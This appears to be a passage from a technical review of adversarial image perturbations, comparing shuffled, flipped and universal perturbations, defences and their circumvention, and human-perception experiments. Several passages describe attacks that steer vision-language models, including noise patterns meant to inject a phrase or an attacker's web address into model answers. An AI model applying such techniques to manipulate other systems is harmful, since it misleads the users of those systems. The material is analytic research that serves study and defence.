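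The approximation is also less reliable for attacks that take many steps. Each step uses the gradient at a new point, so the finished perturbation depends on every gradient along a path that starts at the donor. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of pairs of models during such an attack and found that the two models' gradients may increasingly diverge after the first few steps. If the gradients at two different images also diverge in this way, shuffling should weaken many-step attacks more than one-step attacks.

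### When only the label matters

A linear classifier with two labels is a case where the gradient account is exact. It is also a case where an ordinary shuffle gives the wrong answer. Call the labels +1 and −1, and let the classifier compute a score w·x + b and answer with its sign. The margin of image i is then $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$, up to a constant factor. The best perturbation under a maximum-norm limit is

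$$\delta_i = -y_i \, \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

The only thing about the image in this formula is its label. A batch of a thousand images contains just two different perturbations, one for each label, and each is the exact negative of the other. If recipient i gets donor j's perturbation, its margin changes by

$$y_i \, (w \cdot \delta_j) = -y_i y_j \, \epsilon \sum_k |w_k|$$

If the labels match, $y_i y_j$ is 1 and the margin falls by exactly as much as it would with the recipient's own perturbation. If they differ, the margin rises by the same amount, so the donor's perturbation pushes the recipient further towards its correct class.

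Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a real classifier of this kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. If 3s and 7s are equally common and the donors are random, about half of the recipients get a perturbation made for the other digit. The classifier would get nearly all of those recipients right and nearly all of the others wrong, so the shuffled error rate would be about 50%. An experimenter who attributed the drop from 99% to 50% to the broken pairing would conclude that half of the attack depended on the pairing.

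The average margin is even more misleading. Rises and falls of equal size cancel, so the average change is almost zero and the entire attack appears to depend on the pairing. The spread is more informative, because every margin moves by exactly the same distance, up or down. A test with same-class donors settles the question, because the error rate is again 99% and the pairing has no effect.

With more than two labels, even a linear classifier's perturbations can depend on more than the correct label. The gradient of the margin is the difference between the weights for the correct label and the weights for the closest wrong label, so a cat that the model nearly classifies as a dog gets a different perturbation from a cat that it nearly classifies as a fox. Donors with the same correct label may therefore still produce a pairing effect, and the experimenter would have to match the closest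 wrong label as well to remove it.

### One perturbation with a different result for every image

A shuffle can overstate dependence on the image, as the linear classifier shows, but it can also miss that dependence completely. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single perturbation that would change the labels of many images at once, each to a different target. The same perturbation might make a classifier label a cat as a tree, a tortoise as a plane and a house as a dinosaur. The method is ordinary gradient descent on the perturbation, using the loss averaged over all the images, each with its own randomly chosen target label.

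The network was ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 labels. In batches of about 160 images or fewer, all of them reached their targets within 200 steps. Fort also ran the search on batches of 1,024 images, where the perturbation worked on some of the images, probably the easier ones. The largest pixel change in the perturbations was well above 8 out of 255, a common limit in this research.

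Here the image alone determines which label comes out, but shuffling the perturbations can't reveal this because all the images carry the same one. The shuffled batch would be identical to the matched batch, so the pairing effect is exactly zero, which in an ordinary attack would suggest that the result doesn't depend on the image. Shuffling the target labels would reveal the dependence. If the experimenter scored each image against another image's target, the success rate would drop from 100% to about one in a thousand.

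Fort explains the result with a rough model in which every image has many small regions around it, each with its own label, and the layout around one image is unrelated to the layout around another. A random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving any one image to its target. For 100 images, the chance of reaching every target is 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so a suitable perturbation exists only if each image has roughly 10³⁰⁰ regions around it. A universal perturbation, by contrast, relies on similarities between the layouts around different images.

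Two further tests show that this dependence has little to do with what the pictures depict. In one, Fort replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same average brightness and spread, and the attack worked about as well. In the other, Fort added different random noise to each of 64 copies of one image, then tried to send the copies to 64 different labels with a single perturbation. With very little noise, the copies were nearly identical and the attack could not separate them. When the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.3, they were as easy to separate as 64 unrelated images. But by then the network gave almost no probability to the original label, so the test doesn't show that a single perturbation can fully separate copies that the network still recognises.

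The effect of a shared perturbation can also depend on what the picture shows. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a perturbation that makes a model give a different chosen answer for each class of picture, and reports tests on pictures that were not used to optimise it. The paper notes that Fort's perturbations work only on the images used to compute them. On Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, its pattern produced the chosen answer for 93% of unseen pictures with two classes, 77% with three, 61% with four and 66% with five. A pattern that forced one fixed answer could score at most 20% with five equally common classes, so the model was still using the picture. The success rate fell to 31% with nine classes. The pattern is a border six pixels wide instead of a faint change to the whole image, so the result may not apply to perturbations under a small norm limit.

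The internal features of LLaVA, another vision-language model, suggest how this works. Adding the pattern moved all the pictures to a new region of the feature space, centred on the point for a blank image with the pattern added. Within that region, the pictures still formed separate groups by class. Here the image determines the answer after the perturbation has moved it, whereas Zhang and colleagues described images as behaving like noise to a universal perturbation.

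A shuffle would give the same result for Fort's perturbation and for this one. What separates them is a test on new images.

### Disturbing an answer and choosing it

An attack can have two effects that depend on the image to different degrees. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) separated the two for vision-language models. Liu and Lao prepared 21 noise patterns, each aimed at one of seven phrases, such as an instruction to visit a certain website. They added every pattern to the same seven pictures, asked four models 15 ordinary questions about the altered pictures, and compared the answers with those for the clean pictures. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

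The wording changed substantially in 66.4% of the pairs, according to an automatic comparison of the two texts. A language model rated the change in meaning as substantial or complete in 46.6%. Text related to the intended phrase appeared in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the phrase itself appeared in two.

The automatic measure of disturbance hardly depended on the picture, ranging only from 65.2% to 66.7% across the seven. Nearly all the variation came from the models. Three of the four changed their answers almost every time, and BLIP-2 never did. The judge's ratings varied more, from 33% for a chat screenshot to 52% for a dog photo. Telling how much of the disturbance was general damage would require a comparison with random noise of the same size.

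Liu and Lao conclude that the intended text appeared mostly on pictures that already contained similar text. The closest matches support this. Both verbatim cases were on screenshots. In one, a model that had correctly transcribed a screenshot of computer code described it as a web browser and gave the attacker's web address. In a looser match, a pattern aimed at "card number" made a model find an account number on a scanned shipping bill.

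The weaker matches are less clear. The bill and the code accounted for 24 of the 50 cases, but the dog and a collage of a pop star had eight each, while a screenshot of a web page had five and the chat screenshot had none. The four pictures with text averaged about seven cases each, as did the three without. The evidence that similar text helps therefore comes from a few close matches, and a larger set of pictures could easily change the pattern.

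### The same picture, moved by one pixel

In the remaining hard case, the perturbation stays on its own image but the effect still disappears. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed resizing each image slightly and adding a border of random width before classifying it. To find out why this weakened attacks, they ran a much smaller version of the experiment. They placed 330 by 330 pixel images in a 331 by 331 pixel frame, which leaves four possible positions, one in each corner. They computed perturbations that fooled the network in three positions and then tested them in the fourth.

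For Inception-v3, a widely used classifier, the accuracy on 500 images was as follows.

| Attack | Accuracy in the three positions used by the attack | Accuracy in the fourth position |
|---|---|---|
| one step, limit of 2 per pixel value | 36.4% | 39.6% |
| one step, limit of 10 per pixel value | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| DeepFool (many steps) | 0.9% | 97.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner (many steps) | 0.8% | 70.2% |

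Moving the picture by a single pixel barely weakened the one-step attacks, but it removed most of the effect of the many-step attacks, which had been far stronger before the shift. The label, the texture and everything a person could see stayed the same. The image and its perturbation moved together, so they stayed aligned and only their position in the network's input changed. That can matter because some layers of Inception-v3 compute features only at every second pixel, so a one-pixel shift changes which values they combine.

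These perturbations fail even on their own pictures after a shift of one pixel, so they depend on something much narrower than what the pictures show. In a shuffled control, they would probably have looked highly image-specific, which could have been misread as dependence on the pictures' content.

DeepFool's result partly reflects how the attack works. It searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between two labels, so the image ends up only just on the wrong side and even a slight disturbance can bring it back. The recovery from 0.9% to 97.2% may therefore come from a very small change in margin.

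Later work showed that this sensitivity came from the attacks, not from a fixed property of the classifier. Xie and colleagues had considered attacking all 12,528 combinations of size and position at once, but thought it computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that a random sample was enough. At each step, their attack averaged the gradient over randomly chosen resizings and positions. This reduced the defended Inception-v3's accuracy to zero, from a previous low of 32.8% reported by Xie and colleagues. It also gave every image the attacker's chosen label, with success defined as working ten times out of ten. The largest change to any pixel value was about 8 out of 255.

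Athalye and colleagues concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of positions. So the same network and kind of image allow both perturbations that need exact alignment and perturbations that work at many positions. A shuffled control on one attack tests only the perturbations that attack finds.

Averaging perturbations can also reveal that they depend on what the image shows. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted perturbations for 200 photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. The result looked like a faint version of the object with light and dark reversed. People who saw only the averaged perturbation and a list of 20 classes named the object correctly 80.7%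 of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Adding such a pattern lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. To test whether those features mattered, Menn and colleagues applied only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline. Average accuracy on four networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. The part outside the outline covered a larger area but left accuracy between 61% and 69%.

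This is good evidence that averaged perturbations depend on what the picture shows, but it may not apply to the perturbations that most attacks produce. When Menn and colleagues gave perturbations from a single network to another classifier, the classifier named the object about 5% of the time, no better than chance. The averaged perturbations also depend on alignment. A reversed image of a shark can only cancel a shark in the same place and pose. On a photograph of a shark facing the other way, it would mostly add a second, faint shark. Even a shuffle among sharks could therefore remove much of the effect, although the perturbation depends on what the picture shows.

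## Perturbations that fool a model on almost any image

A shuffled batch sometimes fools a model nearly as well as the matched batch. If the noise batch also does little harm, most of the attack's effect counts as image-independent in the split of the error rate, and each perturbation must contain something that works on most images. Which wrong label the model gives may still depend on the image, as in Fort's multi-attacks. There is good evidence that networks have weaknesses that one perturbation can exploit on most images. It is less clear how much ordinary image-dependent perturbations exploit them, and this depends heavily on the size of the perturbations.

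### The claim that direction matters most

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that a perturbation's direction matters more than its starting point, which is one reason to expect high fooling rates after a shuffle. If a network is close to linear, a perturbation raises the loss on any image where its dot product with the loss gradient is positive, and it causes an error if it is also large enough.

Their experiments test narrower claims. In one, they moved a picture of a handwritten 4 along its own gradient-sign direction and recorded the network's score for every digit. The wrong answers were stable over a wide range of distances instead of occurring in small pockets. This supports the idea that direction matters, but only for one image and the direction computed for it. In another experiment, they made adversarial images for one network and gave them to a simpler, linear classifier. When both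 models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A shuffle would instead keep the same model and apply each perturbation to a different image.

The argument also has a limit in the linear case, where it should work best. In the classifier for 3s and 7s, a perturbation made for one 3 works on every other 3 but makes a 7 harder to misclassify. For a deep network, we have to measure how often, and how strongly, a perturbation made for one image pushes another toward misclassification.

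### One image's perturbation on every other image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for one randomly picked image and measured its fooling rate on the validation images, using CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They did this with the fast gradient sign method and again with DeepFool. Both tests are effectively shuffled controls in which every image receives the perturbation made for the same single image. The comparison also included random noise, the sum of many images' perturbations, the average of the images themselves and a universal perturbation, all rescaled to the same Euclidean norm.

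At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images and random noise on 10%. The conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reports 85% for the universal perturbation, and between 2% and 45% for the other five perturbations. The poster doesn't include the paper's 10% figure for noise, so the two comparisons probably differ in some detail. In the poster's results, a perturbation made for a single image reached at most about half the universal rate. However, one donor image is a very small sample, and a different image might have given a noticeably different result.

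A norm of 2,000 is very large for a perturbation made for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of pixel values, and they put the required noise at about 20,000. With 150,528 values, the smallest adversarial perturbation therefore has a norm of about

$$\frac{20{,}000}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 52$$

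The single-image perturbations in the comparison were nearly 40 times the size typically needed to fool the model on the image a perturbation was made for. They still failed on more than half of the other images.

A rough calculation suggests that the perturbations have little in common. If the nearest boundary between labels is flat, a perturbation of norm 2,000 crosses it when the cosine of the angle between that perturbation and the image's own smallest one is at least 52/2,000, or 0.026. That is an angle of about 88.5 degrees, almost a right angle. The cosine for random noise is typically a tenth of this threshold. Most pairs of images probably fall below the threshold, though it is only a guide because the boundary is unlikely to stay flat over such a distance.

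The same arithmetic explains how a universal perturbation can succeed while aligning only weakly with each image's own perturbation. Suppose the cosine between them is always 0.05. At a norm of 100, the universal perturbation has the effect of a matched perturbation of norm 5 and fools the network on almost no images, while matched perturbations of norm 100 work on most. At a norm of 2,000, it has the effect of a matched perturbation of norm 100, so both kinds work on most images. The error rates would then show almost no pairing effect, and detecting it would require measuring margins or testing at smaller norms.

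### Why a universal weakness may not show up in a shuffle

Shuffled perturbations from random donor images cannot fool a network more often, on average, than the best universal perturbation of the same size. If they fool it on 60% of images on average, at least one of them must work on about 60% or more, and that one is itself a universal perturbation. A high universal fooling rate does not guarantee a high shuffled rate, though, because a network can have a strong universal weakness that attacks on individual images never find, as Wang and colleagues' tissue classifiers did.

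The method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use to find universal perturbations helps explain the gap. It goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current perturbation already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to the perturbation and shrinks the total if it exceeds the norm limit. The method therefore computes each addition on top of the perturbation built so far.

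The plain sum in their comparison makes no such allowance, because each perturbation in it was computed for a clean image. If the perturbations all shared a useful component, the sum should still do well, since the shared part would add up while the rest mostly cancelled out. In the poster's figures, the sum reaches 45% at most. This suggests that different groups of images need different, or even opposite, directions.

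The predicted labels can also help identify a universal pattern. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which labels one universal perturbation produced for each class on GoogLeNet, another classifier, most classes went to one of a few dominant labels. The same check is useful for a shuffled batch. If perturbations from many unrelated donors all produce the same few wrong labels, they are probably exploiting a common weakness.

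### Measuring what the perturbations share

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for common directions among image-dependent perturbations. They computed the smallest perturbation that fooled the model on each of many images, scaled each one to length 1 and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that best fits the collection, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first few directions accounted for much more of the collection than the first few directions of a set of random vectors would.

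They then picked a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 directions. At a norm of 2,000, it fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to compute the directions, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise. This is some of the best evidence for Goodfellow and colleagues' claim, because the 100 directions come entirely from perturbations made for individual images and nobody optimised the final vector.

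Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, use only the first direction, computed from 64 images. Their method works with any image-dependent attack:

1. Compute a perturbation for each image.
2. Scale each one to length 1, giving $u_1, \dots, u_n$.
3. Find the direction v that best fits them all, called the top singular vector.
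4. Use v, scaled to the chosen norm, as a universal perturbation.

The quality of the fit is

$$\lambda = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot v)^2$$

which is the average squared cosine between v and the perturbations. It is 1 if they all lie along one line. It can't fall below 1/n, because v could simply copy one of the perturbations, so 64 completely unrelated perturbations would still give about 0.016. Measuring the squared cosine on new images avoids this problem.

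A theorem by Kamath and colleagues connects λ to the fooling rate. Suppose the matched perturbations have a fooling rate of M and a norm of at most ε. For any δ between 0 and √λ, a perturbation of norm ε/δ along v has a fooling rate of at least

$$M - \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\delta^2}$$

This assumes that an image changes label whenever a perturbation reaches far enough in the direction of the image's own perturbation. With M = 95%, λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the guarantee is about 82% at twice the norm. With λ = 0.1, it can't exceed 5%, however large the perturbation. Universal perturbations may still exist when λ is low, but the theorem then guarantees very little about them.

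Because λ involves squaring, it does not distinguish a direction that helps fool the model from its opposite. In the two-label linear classifier, the perturbations for the two labels are exact negatives, so λ is 1, but adding v to every image pushes them all towards the same label and fools the classifier on only about half. The theorem does not specify the sign of v, and here the sign needed to fool the classifier depends on the image. If the labels were equally common, the average signed cosine between pairs of perturbations would be close to zero. An experimenter who wants to predict the result of a shuffle should report this average as well as λ.

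The single direction was fairly weak in practice. On VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, top singular vectors from three attacks had fooling rates of 10% to 13% when their norm was 4% of the average image's, and 30% to 38% when it was 14.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method did about equally well with the same 64 images (11% and 31%). In its original test, it used 10,000 images and reached 84.5% on the same network at the 4% level. The singular vector performed about as well with 64 images as with 1,024.

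The rates at the 4% level are also close to the 10% that random noise achieved on CaffeNet, so they are poor evidence of a common direction. The rates at 14.2% look more convincing, but confirming them would require a noise batch of the same size. Together with the 38% from the 100-direction space, the results suggest that the perturbations' shared structure is spread over many directions.

### Whether the image or the perturbation dominates

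Zhang and colleagues' comparison of logits suggested that a universal perturbation dominates the image it is added to, while an image-dependent one works only in combination with its own image. For an image a, a perturbation b and their sum c, the measure is the Pearson correlation between the logits for c and those for each part:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

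and likewise for b. A value near 1 means that the two lists of logits rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. In their test with pairs of ordinary photographs, the higher correlation identified the right photograph in 96% of the cases where the sum received the label of one of them.

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a photograph, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The logits for the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean one, and the noise's own logits contributed little. Image-dependent perturbations behaved much like this noise, except that they disrupted the photograph's logits more. Universal perturbations affected the combined image's logits more than the photograph did, though their dominance was weaker when they were untargeted.

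If photographs are only background noise to a universal perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues argue, an attacker should be able to compute one from almost any photographs. To test this, they built targeted universal perturbations from an unrelated image collection and got results comparable to those of methods that used the network's own training data.

### Perturbations made for several images at once

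Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) report a result in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that seems to suggest the opposite. They used ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and computed a perturbation that made an existing network choose that class. They then labelled the perturbed photograph with the chosen class and trained a new network on these photographs and labels. A dog might now be labelled "truck", so most of the labels would look wrong to a person.

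The new network nevertheless classified 74.5% of unperturbed test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from patterns that the perturbations had added consistently across thousands of images. Accuracy was 23.2% when universal perturbations replaced the image-dependent ones. By this measure, image-dependent perturbations carried more information about the classes than universal ones did.

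This doesn't necessarily conflict with the logit analysis. The new network was trained on photographs with their own perturbations added, never on the perturbations alone, so the useful patterns may exist only in the combination. Shuffling could test this by swapping perturbations among photographs with the same chosen class and retraining the network. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from patterns that stay with a perturbation when it is moved to another photograph.

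Park and colleagues also looked at cases between the two extremes by computing each perturbation jointly for K images.

| Images per perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

These figures measure what a new network can learn, not how often the perturbations fool the old one. The large drop in accuracy from one image to two does not seem to come from the images sharing the limited norm, which would give each half a perturbation. When Park and colleagues halved the norm of the single-image perturbations, accuracy was 76.6%, no worse than before. They conclude that a perturbation computed for several images is a different kind of pattern, perhaps because it has to interact with different features in each image.

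Computing universal perturbations from similar images did not remove the difference. Accuracy was 23.9% when the images came from a single class and 27.1% when they came from a single subclass, such as one type of dog. Even a perturbation that only has to work on closely related photographs apparently loses most of what a single-image perturbation contains.

Park and colleagues also shifted each perturbation horizontally or vertically while keeping the photograph still, whereas Xie and colleagues had moved both together in their one-pixel test. Perturbations made for single images were no more effective than chance (10%) once shifted by more than eight pixels, but universal perturbations remained partly effective.

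A universal perturbation should work on a photograph and on a copy shifted to the left. If the network largely ignores shifts, adding the perturbation to the shifted copy has much the same effect as shifting the perturbation to the right and adding it to the original, so the shifted perturbation should work too. An image-dependent perturbation has to work on only one photograph in one position, and nothing in its construction makes it tolerate a shift. If it fails on its own photograph after moving nine pixels, it is unlikely to work on a different photograph, where the edges are in different places.

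### Fixed perturbations in a model of the monkey visual system

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and image-dependent perturbations. They wanted to change the activity of chosen neurons in macaque monkeys by slightly altering the pictures the monkeys saw. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects.

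Each experiment took two days. On the first day, electrodes recorded how neural sites (small clusters of neurons) responded to thousands of photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted an artificial network to some of these sites, typically about ten, and used it to compute perturbations for new photographs. A typical goal was to raise one site's activity without changing the others' much. On the second day, the monkeys viewed the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

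The network predicted that perturbations fitted to each photograph would shift activity in the intended direction by 2.5 to 8 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the normal variation in a site's response to photographs. The typical shift in the monkeys was about 2.7 standard deviations, which was smaller than the network's average prediction but about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes.

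Gaziv and colleagues then used the network to test whether one fixed perturbation could do the same for any photograph. They computed perturbations for a batch of photographs together and added a penalty for differences between the perturbations. As the penalty increased and the perturbations became more alike, the predicted effect shrank to about zero. They tested this only in the network, not in monkeys.

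This prediction also implies that a shuffled batch of perturbations would have almost no effect on average. If one photograph's perturbation had the intended effect on most of the others, it would be a successful fixed perturbation, and the search for one should have found something at least as good. Showing the monkeys photographs with swapped perturbations would test this directly.

The result is compatible with the high fooling rates of universal perturbations because the two tasks have different criteria for success. A universal attack on a classifier can succeed by causing any wrong answer, while Gaziv and colleagues required a particular change with few side effects. A fixed pattern that raised the activity of every site would therefore have counted as a failure.

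Their network was also adversarially trained, meaning that its training images included perturbations so that it would learn to resist them. In Park and colleagues' experiments, universal perturbations needed a larger norm for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one (30 compared with 6 in one test). Some of the difference may therefore come from the type of network and not from anything particular to the visual system.

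### Universal and per-image attacks on vision-language models

Recent work on vision-language models has focused more on universal attacks, mainly because making a new perturbation for every image takes a lot of computation. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies targeted attacks on commercial models. The attacker can't see inside these models, so the method computes a perturbation on publicly available image encoders and relies on it also working on the commercial models.

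Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an attack meant to make a model describe a picture as containing a cat. An earlier per-image method and their universal one both worked on the original picture, but only the universal perturbation worked on an unrelated one. They think the per-image method had relied on shadows in the original picture. On images the attack had not used, their success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal attack, by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. These comparisons are with other universal attacks, so they don't measure how much a per-image attack's success rate drops when its perturbations are applied to new images.

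Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, compare universal perturbations with other attacks, including a per-image attack. They computed the perturbations on one model that accepts several images at once, then tested them on that model and six others. The average success rate was 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. On Qwen-2.5, one of the other models, the universal perturbations succeeded on 82.7% of the questions in one benchmark, while the per-image attack succeeded on 30.8%.

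That gap is weak evidence about image dependence. The per-image attack was designed to make models give harmful answers, not wrong ones, and it may have been weakened by the move to another model. Some of its published numbers also look like copying errors. Its results on one model are identical to those of a different attack, and its results on two other models are identical to each other.

A perturbation that works on almost any image can still work poorly on other models. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), says that per-image perturbations are generally more effective because they can exploit weaknesses specific to each image, but that they take a lot of computation to use on a large scale. The paper's universal attack changes both images and text. Its image perturbation alone disrupted 80.5% of searches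 for an image's caption on the model used to compute it, but only 20.3% on ALBEF, a model with a different design. If an experimenter computes perturbations on one model and tests the shuffled batch on another, a low error rate could therefore come from the change of model rather than the shuffling. Running the matched batch on both models would show how much the change of model alone reduces the effect.

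## Controls that flip, replace or rearrange the perturbation

Many experiments test an attack by altering each image's own perturbation, or replacing it with other content of the same size, rather than moving it to a different image. The table compares the common versions with a swap. Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern varies across the image. Broad patches of light and dark have low frequencies, and fine grain has high ones.

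| Control | What it preserves | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| swap with another image, for comparison | the whole perturbation, including its size, pixel values, spatial frequencies and target class | the pairing of image and perturbation |
| random noise of equal norm | size, on the norm the experimenter matched | pixel values, spatial frequencies and any push towards a target class |
| vertical flip | size on every norm, pixel values, and the mix of coarse and fine detail | alignment with the image, and the upright position of any shape in the pattern, which may remove the push towards the target class |
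| sign reversal | size, spatial frequencies and alignment with the image | direction, so the pattern now tends to push away from the target class |
| scrambled pixels | size and pixel values | spatial frequencies, alignment, shapes and any push towards a target class |
| rearranged patches | size, pixel values and the fine texture inside each patch | coarse structure, alignment and often the push towards the target class; it also adds edges where patches meet |
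| non-optimised content of equal size | size, and the target class if the content shows it | the fit to the model that the attack's search produced |

Random noise is the easiest control to make, although it should match the perturbation on more than one norm. It can also show that an attack's careful design was unnecessary. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop an image generator from editing a photograph. Edits of protected photographs matched the user's text instruction more closely than edits of clean ones, and random noise with a standard deviation of 5 had the same effect.

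Sign reversal is not a neutral baseline. If the margin changes at a steady rate and a perturbation lowers it by 5, the reversed perturbation raises it by 5. Comparing the two is still useful, because general damage tends to lower the margin whichever sign the perturbation has. The experimenter can separate the two parts:

$$\text{directional part} = \frac{m(x+\delta) - m(x-\delta)}{2}$$

$$\text{sign-independent part} = \frac{m(x+\delta) + m(x-\delta)}{2} - m(x)$$

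Suppose the margin is 4 on the clean image, −2 with the perturbation and 8 with the reversed one. The directional part of the change is −5 and the sign-independent part is −1, for a total of −6. A universal perturbation could give the same numbers, so this calculation does not test whether the attack depends on the image it was made for.

### Upside-down perturbations and human observers

The best-known flip control comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, in which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people. They grouped ImageNet's labels into six familiar classes, paired as dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed a perturbation that pushed ten networks towards the other class in the pair, so a photograph of a cat was perturbed towards "dog".

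The largest change to any pixel value was 32 out of 255. People could see a change of that size on the screen, but it generally didn't alter what they called the picture when they had time to look. In the experiment, each photograph appeared for only about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast patterns. The person then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". There were four conditions:

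- image: the photograph alone;
- adv: the photograph with its own perturbation;
- flip: the photograph with its own perturbation turned upside down;
- false: a photograph of something outside the pair, such as an airplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes.

Elsayed and colleagues first tested the effect of flipping the perturbations on two networks that they had not used to compute them. The upright perturbations produced the target class on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the pair of classes, while the flipped ones did so on at most 1.5%.

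Flipped perturbations may still cause errors even when they rarely produce the target class. One of the two networks never chose the target class for the flipped vegetable images, but it classified only 85% of them correctly. It presumably gave the remaining 15% other labels, though it may also have misclassified some of the clean photographs.

Results on the ten original networks are weaker evidence, because Elsayed and colleagues kept only the adv images that fooled all ten. The human comparison doesn't have quite the same problem, because nobody selected the images by how people responded to them.

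People were less accurate on adv than on flip in all three pairs.

| Pair | People tested | Less accurate on adv than on image | Less accurate on adv than on flip | p-value for adv against flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs and cats | 35 | 29 | 22 | below 0.001 |
| spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from averages over all trials, but the counts of people are less decisive. If each person were equally likely to do worse in either condition, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 13 would occur about 18% of the time. The probability is about 15% for 16 people out of 24 and 2% for 23 out of 32. Counting people is a weak test because it ignores how much worse each person did. But a p-value based on pooled trials can be too small if it treats hundreds of answers from one person as independent.

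In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same experiment using each participant's error rate. The rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the results, was 0.66. This is good evidence that people did worse when the perturbation was upright and aligned with the photograph, though the effect was far smaller than in the networks.

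### Why the false condition was needed

The flip controls for the amount of noise in the picture, but an upright perturbation could still make the animal harder to recognise. For example, it might blur the outline of a cat's ears, while the flipped version would change the carpet and leave the ears sharp. With only two buttons, anyone who can't recognise the cat and guesses will choose "dog" half the time. People would then make more mistakes on adv than on flip, even if nothing in the perturbation looked like a dog.

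In the false condition, the image belongs to neither of the two classes people can choose. If the perturbation only made an airplane harder to see, people would have no reason to prefer "dog" when it targets "dog" and "cat" when it targets "cat". In all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. The perturbations in this condition were slightly larger, with a limit of 40.

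A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, suggested that the result might arise because dogs and cats look alike when seen briefly. That could explain confusion between the two, but not why people's choices followed the target.

A resemblance between the original photograph and the target class is harder to rule out. Elsayed and colleagues kept a false image only if it fooled at least seven of the ten networks. A photograph of a wolf probably passes this test more easily when the target is "dog" than when it is "cat". The images aimed at "dog" could therefore have included more dog-like animals than those aimed at "cat", in which case people would have favoured the target even without the perturbations.

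Flipping the perturbations in the false condition would have tested whether the preference for the target class depends on alignment. If people still chose the target class more than half the time, the cause would be the photographs themselves or something in the perturbations that flipping doesn't change. The existing results show a preference for the target class in the false condition and an effect of alignment in the flip condition, but not that the preference depends on alignment.

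### Smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing time

Veerabadran and colleagues also suspected that part of the original effect came from perturbations hiding useful details. When 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones (d = 0.45). The effect therefore did not require time pressure, but it could still have come from the perturbations hiding details.

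In three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and chose which looked more like a certain class, such as a cat. The largest pixel change was between 2 and 16.

| Experiment | The two versions | Preference for the predicted version, above 50% | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one perturbed to look more like its true class, one to look less like it | 3 to 5 points | one version is sharper or blurrier |
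| 3 | one perturbed towards a wrong class, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | one version looks more distorted |
| 4 | one perturbed towards one wrong class, one towards another | 5 to 7 points | people interpret an odd question in different ways |

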